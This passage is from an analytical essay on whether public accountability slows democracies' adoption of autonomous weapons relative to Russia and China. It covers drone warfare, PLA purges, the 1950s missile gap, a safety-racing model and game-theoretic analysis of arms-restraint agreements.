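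Some of this fits the argument about closed systems. The faults were basic, and the published test videos should have raised suspicion because they showed the robot moving over open ground and firing its cannon only while stationary. Task & Purpose later reported that Russia's army was adopting the robot despite this record.

But the story also shows a Russian official criticising a Russian weapon in public, which we would not expect if fear silenced everyone. Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, notes that the ministry had set up a robotics testing centre to deal with manufacturers who oversold their products, and that American manufacturers oversell too. A radio link that fails among buildings is an engineering problem in any country. In a US Navy test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it.

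### Russian drones in 2022

The Russian military already had experience with drones. According to Bendett, its uncrewed aircraft flew more hours over Syria than its crewed ones, on reconnaissance and similar missions. Most of these drones were unarmed. The army received its first Orions, which carry missiles, in 2020, almost two decades after the first American strike from a Predator.

In February 2022, Russia therefore had a respectable reconnaissance drone, the Orlan-10, but few armed drones and far too few of the small ones that infantry needed. Families and volunteers bought Chinese quadcopters for the soldiers. Yury Borisov, the deputy prime minister responsible for the arms industry, admitted that year that the military had been late to take drones seriously. By September, Russia was attacking with Shaheds, cheap one-way drones designed in Iran.

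Nobody has measured how much of this delay the political system caused. Russia's electronics industry had never recovered from the Soviet collapse, and generals who favored artillery had little interest in quadcopters, just as American naval pilots had little interest in a strike drone.

Individual cases show some of the habits Talmadge describes. In July 2023 Major General Ivan Popov complained to his superiors that his troops could not locate Ukrainian artillery and were dying because of it. They dismissed him, and a court later jailed him for fraud, which he denied. In September 2024 a commander broke up an experienced drone team and sent its members to attack as infantry. Two of the pilots died, leaving a video in which one accused commanders of lying to their superiors.

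### How Russia caught up

Vladimir Putin said that his forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. These are his own figures, and Ukraine made more drones, but Ukrainian records confirm the trend. On the night of 7 September 2025, Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian attack drones and decoys. Russia also set up a factory in Tatarstan to build its own version of the Shahed. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024* (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that the revenues of the two big Russian arms groups it had data for rose by 23% in 2024. The following year's edition, by Lopes da Silva and others (2026), reports another 21% rise.

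Russia also improved how it used the drones. In August 2024 the new defence minister, Andrei Belousov, set up Rubikon, a centre that develops tactics and equipment, trains other units and sends its own crews to the most important parts of the front. Its crews mainly attack supply vehicles and Ukrainian drone pilots, who are harder to replace than their machines. In early 2025 they helped cut the supply roads to Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, who soon had to withdraw. Russia was also the first of the two countries to widely use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so cannot be jammed.

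Some Russian drones now appear to find targets by themselves. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the V2U, a small attack drone, navigates by comparing the ground with stored images and uses AI to search for and select targets. If the description is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon system by the Pentagon's definition, and Russia was using it at about the time terminal guidance spread in Ukraine. The agency's analysts had examined wreckage, from which they could identify the drone's computer but not how often it chose targets without a person.

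This record is strong evidence against the claim that authoritarian armies can't learn. Between 2022 and 2025, Putin's government if anything became more repressive and had more reason to fear a coup, since the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in June 2023. Yet within about three years, Russia's army was competing with Ukraine's in a field where it had been far behind.

Russia managed this partly by making exceptions. Rubikon had a minister's backing, good equipment and experienced crews, much as Saddam's Republican Guard had privileges that he denied to most of his army. The government also tolerated military bloggers who complained about bad equipment and foolish commanders, as long as they did not criticize Putin. After the two pilots died, the bloggers' anger led Belousov to order an inquiry. The bloggers gave the army some of the criticism that a free press provides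 elsewhere, though they could never be sure how much criticism the government would allow. Igor Girkin, a former commander who insulted Putin as well as his generals, went to prison.

Ordinary units seem to have changed less. Washington Monthly (2026) cites a Congressional Research Service finding that the Russian army has adapted its tactics, for example by infiltrating in small groups, but adds that promotion still depends heavily on patronage and bribery. This is consistent with Talmadge's expectation that an outside threat will overcome coup-proofing slowly and partially, if at all.

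Foreign designs and parts also shortened the delay. Iran supplied the Shahed's design, China sells most of the small motors and batteries, and the V2U's computer used an American Nvidia chip. Scarazzato and colleagues report that Russian arms companies still depend on foreign electronics and lack skilled workers. An autocracy without such suppliers might have taken much longer.

### The purge of China's generals

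Xi Jinping has removed most of the people who ran China's army, although by Talmadge's reasoning China's leaders should have little need for coup-proofing. The ruling party has controlled the army since before the People's Republic was founded, and no general has seized power.

The campaign covered procurement early on. In July 2023 the department that buys the military's equipment asked the public for information about corruption going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that time, lost his job as defence minister three months later, and in 2024 the party expelled him for bribery. Bloomberg reported that American intelligence had learned of missiles filled with water instead of fuel and of silo lids that did not open properly. If that is true, the faults persisted for years in a force that answers directly to the top leadership.

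The purge then reached people Xi had chosen himself. *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026), an article in the strongly anti-communist Epoch Times, cites a CSIS estimate that more than 100 senior commanders had probably been purged since 2022. In June 2026 six more generals lost their seats in the legislature, according to *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (Zhang, 2026). In August the government removed Zhang Youxia, once the country's highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The commission used to have seven members and had only two active ones left, according to *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (AsiaOne, 2026).

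The two are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who oversees discipline in the military. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the party promoted Zhang Shengmin to its Politburo in October. He is a former political commissar, an officer responsible for loyalty, and led the purges, according to Wright's *China’s Military Purges Accelerate* (2026). Zhang Youxia and Liu were among the few serving generals who had seen combat, in the border fighting with Vietnam in the 1970s and 1980s. Replacing combat veterans with an officer who enforces discipline is consistent with coup-proofing.

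A real fight against corruption might also look like this, because Zhang Youxia had run military procurement before Li Shangfu. Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) reports that a party official said on 30 October that the leadership had "eliminated serious hidden dangers" in the party and the military. The same article cites analysts who think Xi was clearing the way to extend his rule. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

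Many senior PLA posts still appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders in August, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). An acting commander has little reason to risk a career on an untried weapon. Analysts cited in Loo's *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (2026) expect tighter party control to slow local initiative more generally. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither comes with an example of a programme that suffered.

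### What the purges delayed

The arms revenues of Chinese companies are the best measure of an effect on weapons. Scarazzato and colleagues estimate that those of the eight largest companies fell by 10% in 2024, while those of most large arms companies elsewhere grew.

| Company | Main products | Change in arms revenue, 2024 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORINCO | Land systems | −31% | The government reviewed or delayed major contracts after removing two executives |
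| CASC | Missiles and space | −16% | Military satellite and launch projects slipped after its president's dismissal |
| AVIC | Aircraft | −1.3% | Aircraft deliveries slowed |
| CSSC | Warships | +8.7% | None given |

Nan Tian, who directs SIPRI's research on arms production, said that the corruption cases added to uncertainty about when China would have its new capabilities. At NORINCO and CASC, at least, the link between dismissals and delayed contracts is fairly direct.

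The setback seems to have been short. Chinese arms companies' revenues have since recovered, according to VnExpress' *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục sau chiến dịch* (2026). That suggests many of the contracts were delayed by about a year, though individual projects may have been delayed longer.

Revenue is a rough guide to delays in arms production. Analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British research centre, found that four of China's seven big state arms groups had lost revenue. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026), they attributed the decline to the purges and to the army forcing suppliers to lower their prices. Lower prices can reduce a company's revenue without delaying production, and they can allow the military to buy more.

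All of these figures group uncrewed systems with tanks and satellites. In February 2025, shortly after its worst year, NORINCO presented a vehicle that it said could provide combat support autonomously using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A trade display proves little about what soldiers have, but the company was evidently still working on autonomy.

### What Chinese officers write about their own army

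Since the mid-2010s, Chinese military publications have repeatedly criticized some of their own military's commanders for the "five incapables", meaning that they cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. An army that discourages initiative could produce such commanders, but the cause could also be inexperience, because China has not fought a war since 1979.

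In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. The writers complained that the army had too little good data, partly because it has not fought a war recently. They worried about weak sensors and networks, poor testing, and systems that an enemy could deceive. Some doubted that commanders could trust a machine whose reasoning they could not follow.

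Most of these complaints could also come from the Pentagon, since missing data and untrustworthy software are problems for all militaries. They show that China faces obstacles, but not that its political system causes them. The articles may also omit political causes, because an officer can safely ask for better sensors but not for a freer press. And writers may exaggerate a gap, since they are often asking for money to close it.

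### What China has built anyway

China's largest advantage in uncrewed systems is its factories. DJI, a company in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's civilian drones, and both armies in Ukraine rely on Chinese motors, batteries and magnets. A military that wants a million small drones needs suppliers for these parts. The United States makes far fewer than a million small drones and is still trying to replace the Chinese components in them.

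China has also built expensive systems. At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, it displayed stealthy attack drones, aircraft meant to fly beside crewed fighters, very large uncrewed submarines and armed four-legged robots. Two months later the *Sichuan*, an assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult for launching drones, began sea trials. China may become the first country to send stealthy strike drones to sea, because the US Navy chose a tanker drone over a strike drone.

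The parade shows that China can build these machines, though several of the models may have been prototypes or mock-ups. It doesn't show whether China can fight with them. To coordinate drones with ships and crewed aircraft, a military needs practice, honest reports about what went wrong and junior officers who are allowed to improvise, and coup-proofing damages all three. Until China fights or its exercises become easier to observe, outsiders can judge its hardware much better than its skill in using it.

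### Which failures the world gets to see

War made Russia's weaknesses visible. Reporters filmed stalled columns, Ukrainian engineers took captured drones apart, and soldiers complained online. China has had no such test. If a Chinese ground robot lost its radio link for an hour and a half in an exercise in Tibet, probably nobody outside the army would hear of it. A targeting system that worked well in the same exercise would also stay secret.

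Analysts who want examples of authoritarian failure keep returning to Russia in 2022, and may treat one army at its worst moment as typical. Those who want examples of authoritarian speed tend to cite China's parades, which are also unrepresentative because the government chooses what everyone sees. Even Xi's purges are hard to interpret, because they show how many people he has punished but not how much those people stole or how many others like them remain.

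Evidence that a government can't easily hide deserves more weight. Satellites can photograph a new ship, wreckage reveals a drone's parts, and an enemy's air force can count attacks. This evidence favours China and, since 2023, Russia, but almost all of it is about hardware. Hidden faults in software, training and reporting could be large, and these are the faults that Talmadge's theory and *Spirals of Delusion* predict.

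### The same faults in democracies

Corruption and false reporting are common in democracies too. The contractor Leonard Francis bribed US Navy officers for years with cash, luxury travel and prostitutes, while overcharging the Navy by tens of millions of dollars. Officers also file false reports even when they don't fear prison. In Vietnam, American officers inflated counts of enemy dead because their superiors judged them by those counts. In 2015 two researchers at the US Army War College found that officers routinely certified training that had not taken place, mainly because the army required more than anyone had time for.

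Political leaders can interfere with promotions in democracies too. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the Navy without accusing either of any specific failure. But both were free to speak to reporters afterwards, while Zhang Youxia disappeared from public view.

American programmes can also face longer delays than the Chinese contracts that the purges held up. Scarazzato and colleagues describe delays and cost overruns as a problem everywhere but "especially pronounced" in the United States. Openness has revealed these problems there but not solved them. The F-35 fighters delivered in 2024 arrived an average of 238 days late. The Sentinel nuclear missile was 81% over its original budget, enough to trigger a review that by law can end a programme, but the Pentagon kept it because it saw no alternative.

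The systems therefore differ in degree, mainly in how long a fault can stay hidden. Investigators took years to catch Francis, but catching him did not depend on a war or on his friends losing a power struggle.

### How long are the delays on each side?

The handicap claim's fourth premise is that authoritarian states face no equal or larger delay. Russia before 2022 is a clear exception. It armed its drones more than a decade after Britain, although it had capable engineers, plenty of oil money and several wars to use them in. It was still a few years ahead of Germany, where the dispute in parliament accounts for perhaps three to five years of the delay. Russia's political system explains only part of its delay, as accountability does for Germany's.

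The idea that public accountability handicaps democracies has looked stronger since 2022. Russia needed about three years of war to become competitive with Ukraine in drone warfare, but by then it was using far more drones than any democracy at peace. Its government compelled companies and regions to build them, and no election or court interrupted the effort. However, Ukraine, a more open society with a smaller economy, had adapted sooner.

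China is the hardest case and the most important, because it is the country American officials mostly have in mind when they worry about falling behind. Outsiders can estimate only one delay there, of roughly a year on some contracts, none of which are known to involve autonomous weapons. Google's departure could have delayed part of Project Maven by about as long, and Germany's dispute lasted longer. The premise is therefore false of authoritarian states in general, but it may well be true of China.

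## What does the answer imply for an arms race?

A democracy that gets cheap autonomous drones a year or two late will probably suffer little lasting harm, because it can copy what its rivals have built. Being late to reorganise its forces around AI could do it much more harm. But governments find it hard to tell how far behind they are, and one that believes it is losing may cut testing to catch up even if it is ahead. In the late 1950s, for example, many American leaders wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in the missile race.

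### How long a lead lasts

According to Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on what countries need in order to adopt it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he writes that an innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive, and even more slowly if the technology has no civilian use, because then only militaries pay to develop it. It also spreads slowly if it disrupts an armed force's organisation, as the US Navy's strike drone would have done.

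When an innovation is cheap and commercial, the first country to adopt it soon loses its advantage. Companies in the 19th century built railways to move goods, so no army kept a lead in railways for long. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, are expensive and have no civilian use, and Horowitz considers them uniquely hard to copy. The United States had a stealth attack aircraft in service in 1983, while China had no stealth fighter in service until 2017.

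Organisation can matter even when militaries have the same equipment. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out how to use them together, and it defeated France in six weeks. Horowitz thinks the leading military is usually the most likely to miss such a change, since it sees the least reason to reorganise.

AI could be easy or hard for armed forces to adopt. Trained software is cheap to copy, but some military software has no close civilian equivalent, and an armed force may need new specialists and new promotion rules to use it. The table applies the theory to two examples, and its last row is a rough estimate.

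| | Targeting software on a cheap attack drone | Software that coordinates ships, aircraft and drones in battle |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Commercial chips and a small aircraft | Secure networks, many sensors, expensive ships and aircraft |
| Civilian equivalent | Software that recognises objects in pictures | Nothing close |
| Change for the armed forces | Small, since crews already fly similar drones | Large, since commanders hand over some decisions |
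| Likely lead for the first adopter | Months to a few years | Possibly a decade or more |

Loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it, have spread about as fast as the theory predicts for cheap drones. Until about 2015, the main one in service was Israel's Harpy, which targets radars. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, published in 2024, counts at least 24 models in 16 countries, though the models vary a lot in how much they do without an operator.

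Short leads can still matter once a war is under way. Ukrainian companies were making fibre-optic drones within about a year of Russia's, but by then Russian ones had helped push Ukrainian troops out of the Kursk region.

In peacetime, a country that is a year behind in cheap drones is in danger only if a war starts during that year. The gap could lead an enemy to start one, but the enemy would be taking a large risk for an advantage that might last only months. Germany argued over armed drones for more than a year, and its soldiers in Afghanistan never got the ones that many officers wanted for them. Not having them put the soldiers at a disadvantage but did not change the balance of power.

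The delays that could change it are mostly in the right-hand column, where, according to the theory, the obstacles are inside the armed forces. Voters rarely have a view on matters such as how a navy promotes its software specialists, so public accountability seems to have the least influence over the most harmful kind of delay.

### Hurrying because the other side is hurrying

Even a harmless lag can lead to an arms race if leaders think it is dangerous. Horowitz expects pressure to race however fast military AI spreads. If it spreads slowly, countries will fear falling too far behind to catch up, and if it spreads quickly, they will feel they have to move fast to keep up. Governments can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier but can't easily measure the rival's algorithms, so they tend to assume the worst.

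American officials now justify speed in these terms. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system follows the intentions of its makers and users.

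Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers". He ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by law, and he wanted soldiers to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he described barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He justified these measures by pointing to rivals. According to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*, he said that American dominance would ensure "no adversary can exploit this technology" to put the country at risk.

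Yet the strategy assumes that the United States is ahead, since Hegseth told the military to "build on its lead". Leaders evidently do not need to believe in a handicap in order to race. But if they think checks on government are slowing the country down, they will remove those checks, rather than just build more missiles as they would if they thought they had too few. If most of the delay comes from late budgets and rival armed services, removing the checks will not make the country much faster.

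Not every American reform rests on that theory. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that the new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. Much of the evidence also suggests that procurement is to blame.

Chinese military writers cite American conduct in turn. In an April 2026 commentary, PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper, urged the army to adopt AI faster and called doing so "inevitable". Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that the commentary cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations. PLA Daily is an official paper and seldom departs from the leadership's line, though its commentaries are not government decisions. Liu's newspaper, the South China Morning Post,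 has also reported a Chinese warning to the United States against letting AI "determine life and death" in battle.

Each government can read what the other is planning. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), from China's state news agency, reported that the Pentagon had requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them. Chinese generals can cite that figure when they ask for more money, and American generals can then cite China's response to support their own requests.

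The same habit appears in the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most tasks. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* observes that Americans often invoke China as a reason to race, and offers the translation to show what Chinese officers themselves write.

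None of these statements proves that fear of the rival caused a particular decision, because officials may cite a rival to win support for something they wanted anyway. The best-documented case of a false belief contributing to an arms race is older, and historians can now read both sides' records.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies soon forecast that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed.

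The journalist Fred Kaplan found no solid evidence behind that number. He explains that analysts had earlier predicted 500 long-range Soviet bombers, and that when the bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence in effect replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" (chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history of the episode).

The forecasts then fell as the evidence improved.

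| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | About 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | Between the Air Force figure and the Army and Navy figure |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Count that historians now accept | About 4 |

The figure of 10 to 25 comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a declassified intelligence estimate. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50. Another document from the same month in the State Department collection reports that the agencies' figures had ranged from "a few" to 125. The United States had 57 ICBMs, so the gap was in its favour.

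Soviet secrecy made the mistake possible, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged it by boasting of mass production. American analysts also struggled to interpret how few Soviet ICBM tests they detected. By August 1958 they had detected only six, far too few for a country about to deploy hundreds of the missiles, but they kept their old estimate for more than a year because they had no better one.

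The high estimates persisted because they served the interests of the people who promoted them. According to Bird and Bird, the most exaggerated came from the Air Force, the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. Senator Stuart Symington, who hoped to become president, accused the government of underestimating the danger. His main informant, Thomas Lanphier, worked for Convair, which built American ICBMs. John F. Kennedy then campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 spy flights, but he did not want to reveal what the flights had shown.

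If accountability handicaps democracies, a legislature, a press and an election campaign should slow the adoption of weapons. In the United States after Sputnik, all three pushed for more weapons sooner. Bird and Bird report that the country began or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time. In 1961, satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel who spied for the West finally showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. President Lyndon Johnson admitted in 1967, "We were building things we didn't need to build."

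By then the United States had about 1,000 ICBMs, and the Soviet Union was building fast enough to overtake it within a few years. The American build-up was only one reason, since Soviet leaders had long wanted several hundred ICBMs, according to the September 1961 estimate. But many historians think the real missile gap, which favoured the United States, was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

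A false belief that a rival is ahead in autonomous weapons could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did, because satellite photographs can show a launch site but not whether a parked drone is able to choose its own targets. A government could also underestimate a rival that was ahead and become complacent.

### A model in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show how a race can make every competitor less careful. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that the model fits other technology races in which the winner gains a lot. It has five variables:

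- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When it is high, a team gains little by being reckless.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

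Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow the team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The model assumes that the teams settle where none could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes a win worth less. More enmity between teams strengthens the incentive to cut safety, and in most cases having more teams does too. A higher *µ* makes the race safer.

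Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the risk averages 33%, because a team that knows it is weak gives up safety to improve its chance of winning. If both know everything, the risk averages 42%, because a leader also gives up safety when it knows a rival is close behind.

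### One side overestimates its lag

The numbers in this example are invented. A democracy and a rival country are racing to field an autonomous weapon, and *s* is how thoroughly each country tests its weapon. As before, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. The democracy's true capability is 1.2 and its rival's is 1.0.

Armstrong and colleagues show that if each country knows only its own capability, its best choice is *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *c* / 2. The democracy chooses 0.6 and scores 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, while the rival chooses 0.5 and scores 0.5. The democracy wins, with a 40% risk of disaster.

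Now suppose the democracy's officials are convinced that public accountability has held them back, and they estimate their own capability at 0.8. They cut testing to 0.4. Their true capability is still 1.2, so they score 0.8 and win by more than before. But they would have won without the cut, which only raised the risk of disaster to 60%.

The rival may notice that the democracy has cut its testing. With enmity this high, the rival gains nothing by losing safely, so it will cut its own testing too if that lets it win, and the democracy then has to respond. In the model, once both sides know each other's strength, the leader's safety settles at its lead divided by *e*, which is 0.2.

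| Situation | Democracy's level of testing | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Each country judges its own capability correctly | 0.6 | 40% |
| The democracy underrates itself | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both know both capabilities and respond to each other | 0.2 | 80% |

Exaggerating the harm of coming second is also dangerous. If losing the race means being behind for only a year, enmity in the model should be low. If *e* = 0.25 for both countries and each again knows only its own capability, the democracy would choose 0.96, and the risk would fall from 40% to 4%.

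In the model, accurate information does the most harm in a close race, but it can also make a race safer. If the democracy learned that it led by a full point, it could choose complete safety without falling behind. The United States made a similar discovery when it learned the truth about the missile gap and found that it had a comfortable lead.

Researchers disagree about whether secrecy or speed is the greater danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger of an AGI race is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the danger, because competitors are already cutting corners. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so even a fear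 with no technical basis could provoke an attack.

Unlike the race in the model, a real contest over autonomous weapons has no single finishing line, and most failures of a small drone would be accidents rather than disasters for both countries. Testing also helps an army win, because a drone that crashes or attacks its own side is not much use. The model therefore fits best where a precaution protects someone other than the army that takes it. A hurried military has most reason to drop precautions of this kind, such as tests that protect foreign civilians and limits that stop two countries' machines from escalating a clash by accident.

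### If the warnings are right

People who warn of a handicap can answer that building too many drones wastes money, but building too few may lose a war. The same reasoning about missiles was a serious argument in 1960. A forecast in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* collection implied that Soviet missiles would be able to cripple most American bomber bases during 1961, whether one used the CIA's numbers or the Air Force's. A president who waited for proof would have risked the country's ability to retaliate.

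Exaggerated warnings can also be useful. In the 1930s Winston Churchill overstated the size of the German air force, but the fighters and radar stations that Britain built in those years helped it survive in 1940.

China's effort is real. In a March 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that the Chinese military is turning its plans for AI into working capabilities. According to Shimabukuro (2026), their article draws on more than 9,000 requests for AI-related proposals and nearly 3,000 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The requests show what the military wants rather than what it has, but so many of them are hard to dismiss as propaganda.

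Horowitz's theory also supports the warnings in one of its two scenarios, where the most important military AI is hard to copy. In that case, he thinks a Chinese military that developed it sooner, or was more willing to use it, might shift the balance of power in Asia, provided the software worked as designed and resisted hacking. Public accountability could then weaken the US position in Asia if it made the United States less willing to use such software.

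The sensible response to that possibility is to speed up oversight rather than weaken it, because weaker oversight increases the risk in the model and may not save much time. Germany could have given the public its say and probably avoided most of the delay by holding a year of hearings and then a binding vote, instead of an examination with no deadline. Testers can work alongside developers from the start instead of waiting for a finished weapon, and a legislature can pass the defence budget on time.

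Parts of Hegseth's strategy fit this approach. He wants small teams to give soldiers software, collect their complaints within days and send out corrections, which would help to find faults early. Waiving tests does not fit, because it saves time by not looking for faults. He also ordered monthly figures on how fast the main projects deploy. The log of failures and near misses that the Senate committee wants would show whether that speed was worthwhile.

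The missile gap also suggests preferring measures that would make sense even if the fear proved false. Spreading bombers across more bases and putting missiles on submarines made American forces harder to destroy, however many missiles the Soviets had. For autonomous weapons, similar measures would be factories that can expand quickly and better defences against drones. They would help a country if it was behind, and would not require it to field untested weapons if it wasn't.

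### When wars cost fewer votes

The argument for speed also assumes that having these weapons makes a country safer. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the weapons will make wars more common by making them politically easier to start. Sauer and Schörnig expected the same effect from weapons that keep a country's own soldiers safe.

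The danger includes wars between strong countries as well as invasions of weak ones. Two strong countries might begin with small clashes between machines, which seem to risk little but could grow into a larger war. Better technology would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because more capable machines let a government risk fewer soldiers. Even weapons that spare civilians could raise total deaths. If each war killed half as many people but wars became three times as common, total deaths would rise by 50%.

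Weaker opponents would also adapt. If they could not kill an invader's soldiers on the battlefield, they might turn to terrorism or assassination to make the invader's public suffer from the war.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The United States carried out drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia for years with little protest at home, as the argument predicts. But nobody has shown that drones have made wars between states more frequent. Leaders also have other reasons to avoid war, such as its expense and the chance of losing. The effect should be larger in democracies, because autocrats who worry less about casualties are less restrained by them to begin with. Even autocrats worry about casualties somewhat. After an unpopular call-up in 2022, Vladimir Putin relied mainly on well-paid recruits.

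Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that governments publish broadly what their autonomous weapons can do, and that they keep a significant number of people on the battlefield. An elected leader would find the second proposal very hard to defend, because they would have to tell voters that their soldiers must stay in danger so that the country remains reluctant to fight.

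## Does a handicap strengthen or weaken the case for restraint agreements?

A state that expects to lose an arms race gains more from ending it, so a democracy that adopts autonomous weapons slowly should want an agreement to limit them. For the same reason, its faster rival should be less interested in one. The agreement is also riskier for the democracy if the rival can cheat in secret and the democracy can't. The strength of the case for an agreement therefore depends on the size of the handicap and on how well each side can check the other's compliance.

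Warnings that democracies can't safely restrict themselves are usually about unilateral restraint, such as when Germany left its drones unarmed for years while other countries armed theirs. A restraint agreement restricts the rival too, so these warnings may be a weak argument against one. Unilateral restraint can even make an agreement harder to get, because the rival already has some of what it would otherwise have to make concessions for. Many Americans seem to recognize the difference, since most want a treaty banning these weapons but would build them if other countries did.

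### When would each side sign?

A simple model combines the two arguments. A democracy signs an agreement if

T − qL > R − h

Here T is the value to the democracy of a kept agreement, and R is the value of racing if the democracy had no lag. The lag lowers the value of racing by h. The rival cheats undetected with probability q, and the democracy then loses L.

The rival signs if

T′ − q′L′ > R′ + g

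Letters with a prime (′) are the rival's values, so q′ is the chance that the democracy cheats undetected. The rival gains g from the democracy's lag, which makes racing more attractive to the rival.

Suppose that for both sides a kept agreement is worth 10, racing without a lag is worth 7, and undetected cheating by the other side lowers the payoff by 10. The rival is a closed society, so q, the chance that it cheats undetected, is 0.4. The democracy is open, so q′, the same chance for the democracy, is 0.1. An agreement is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the democracy and 10 − 1 = 9 to the rival. Suppose also that the rival gains exactly what the democracy loses from its lag.

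| Cost of the democracy's lag | Democracy: agreement or racing | Rival: agreement or racing | Who would sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 or 7 | 9 or 7 | Only the rival |
| 1.5 | 6 or 5.5 | 9 or 8.5 | Both |
| 3 | 6 or 4 | 9 or 10 | Only the democracy |

A larger lag makes the democracy more willing to agree and the rival less willing. With these numbers, a moderate handicap makes an agreement possible, but a large one rules it out unless the democracy offers a concession. It can do so and still gain, because in every row the two sides together get 15 from an agreement and 14 from racing. At a lag of 3, a concession worth 1.5 would leave the democracy with 4.5, compared with 4 from racing, and the rival with 10.5, compared with 10. So a handicap mostly worsens the terms a democracy can expect.

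The democracy's openness makes its violations harder to hide, so its promises are worth more to the rival. If it could hide violations as easily as the rival can, q′ would be 0.4, the agreement would be worth only 6 to the rival, and the rival would refuse in every row.

But a slow democracy may also take longer to rearm once it discovers that the rival has cheated, so L may grow with the lag. If L rises from 10 to 12 in the middle row, the agreement is worth 5.2 to the democracy, less than the 5.5 it gets from racing, so it refuses. Slow rearmament matters little for cheap attack drones, where latecomers catch up fast, but it could matter a great deal for software that coordinates a whole force in battle.

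### What a slower democracy can offer

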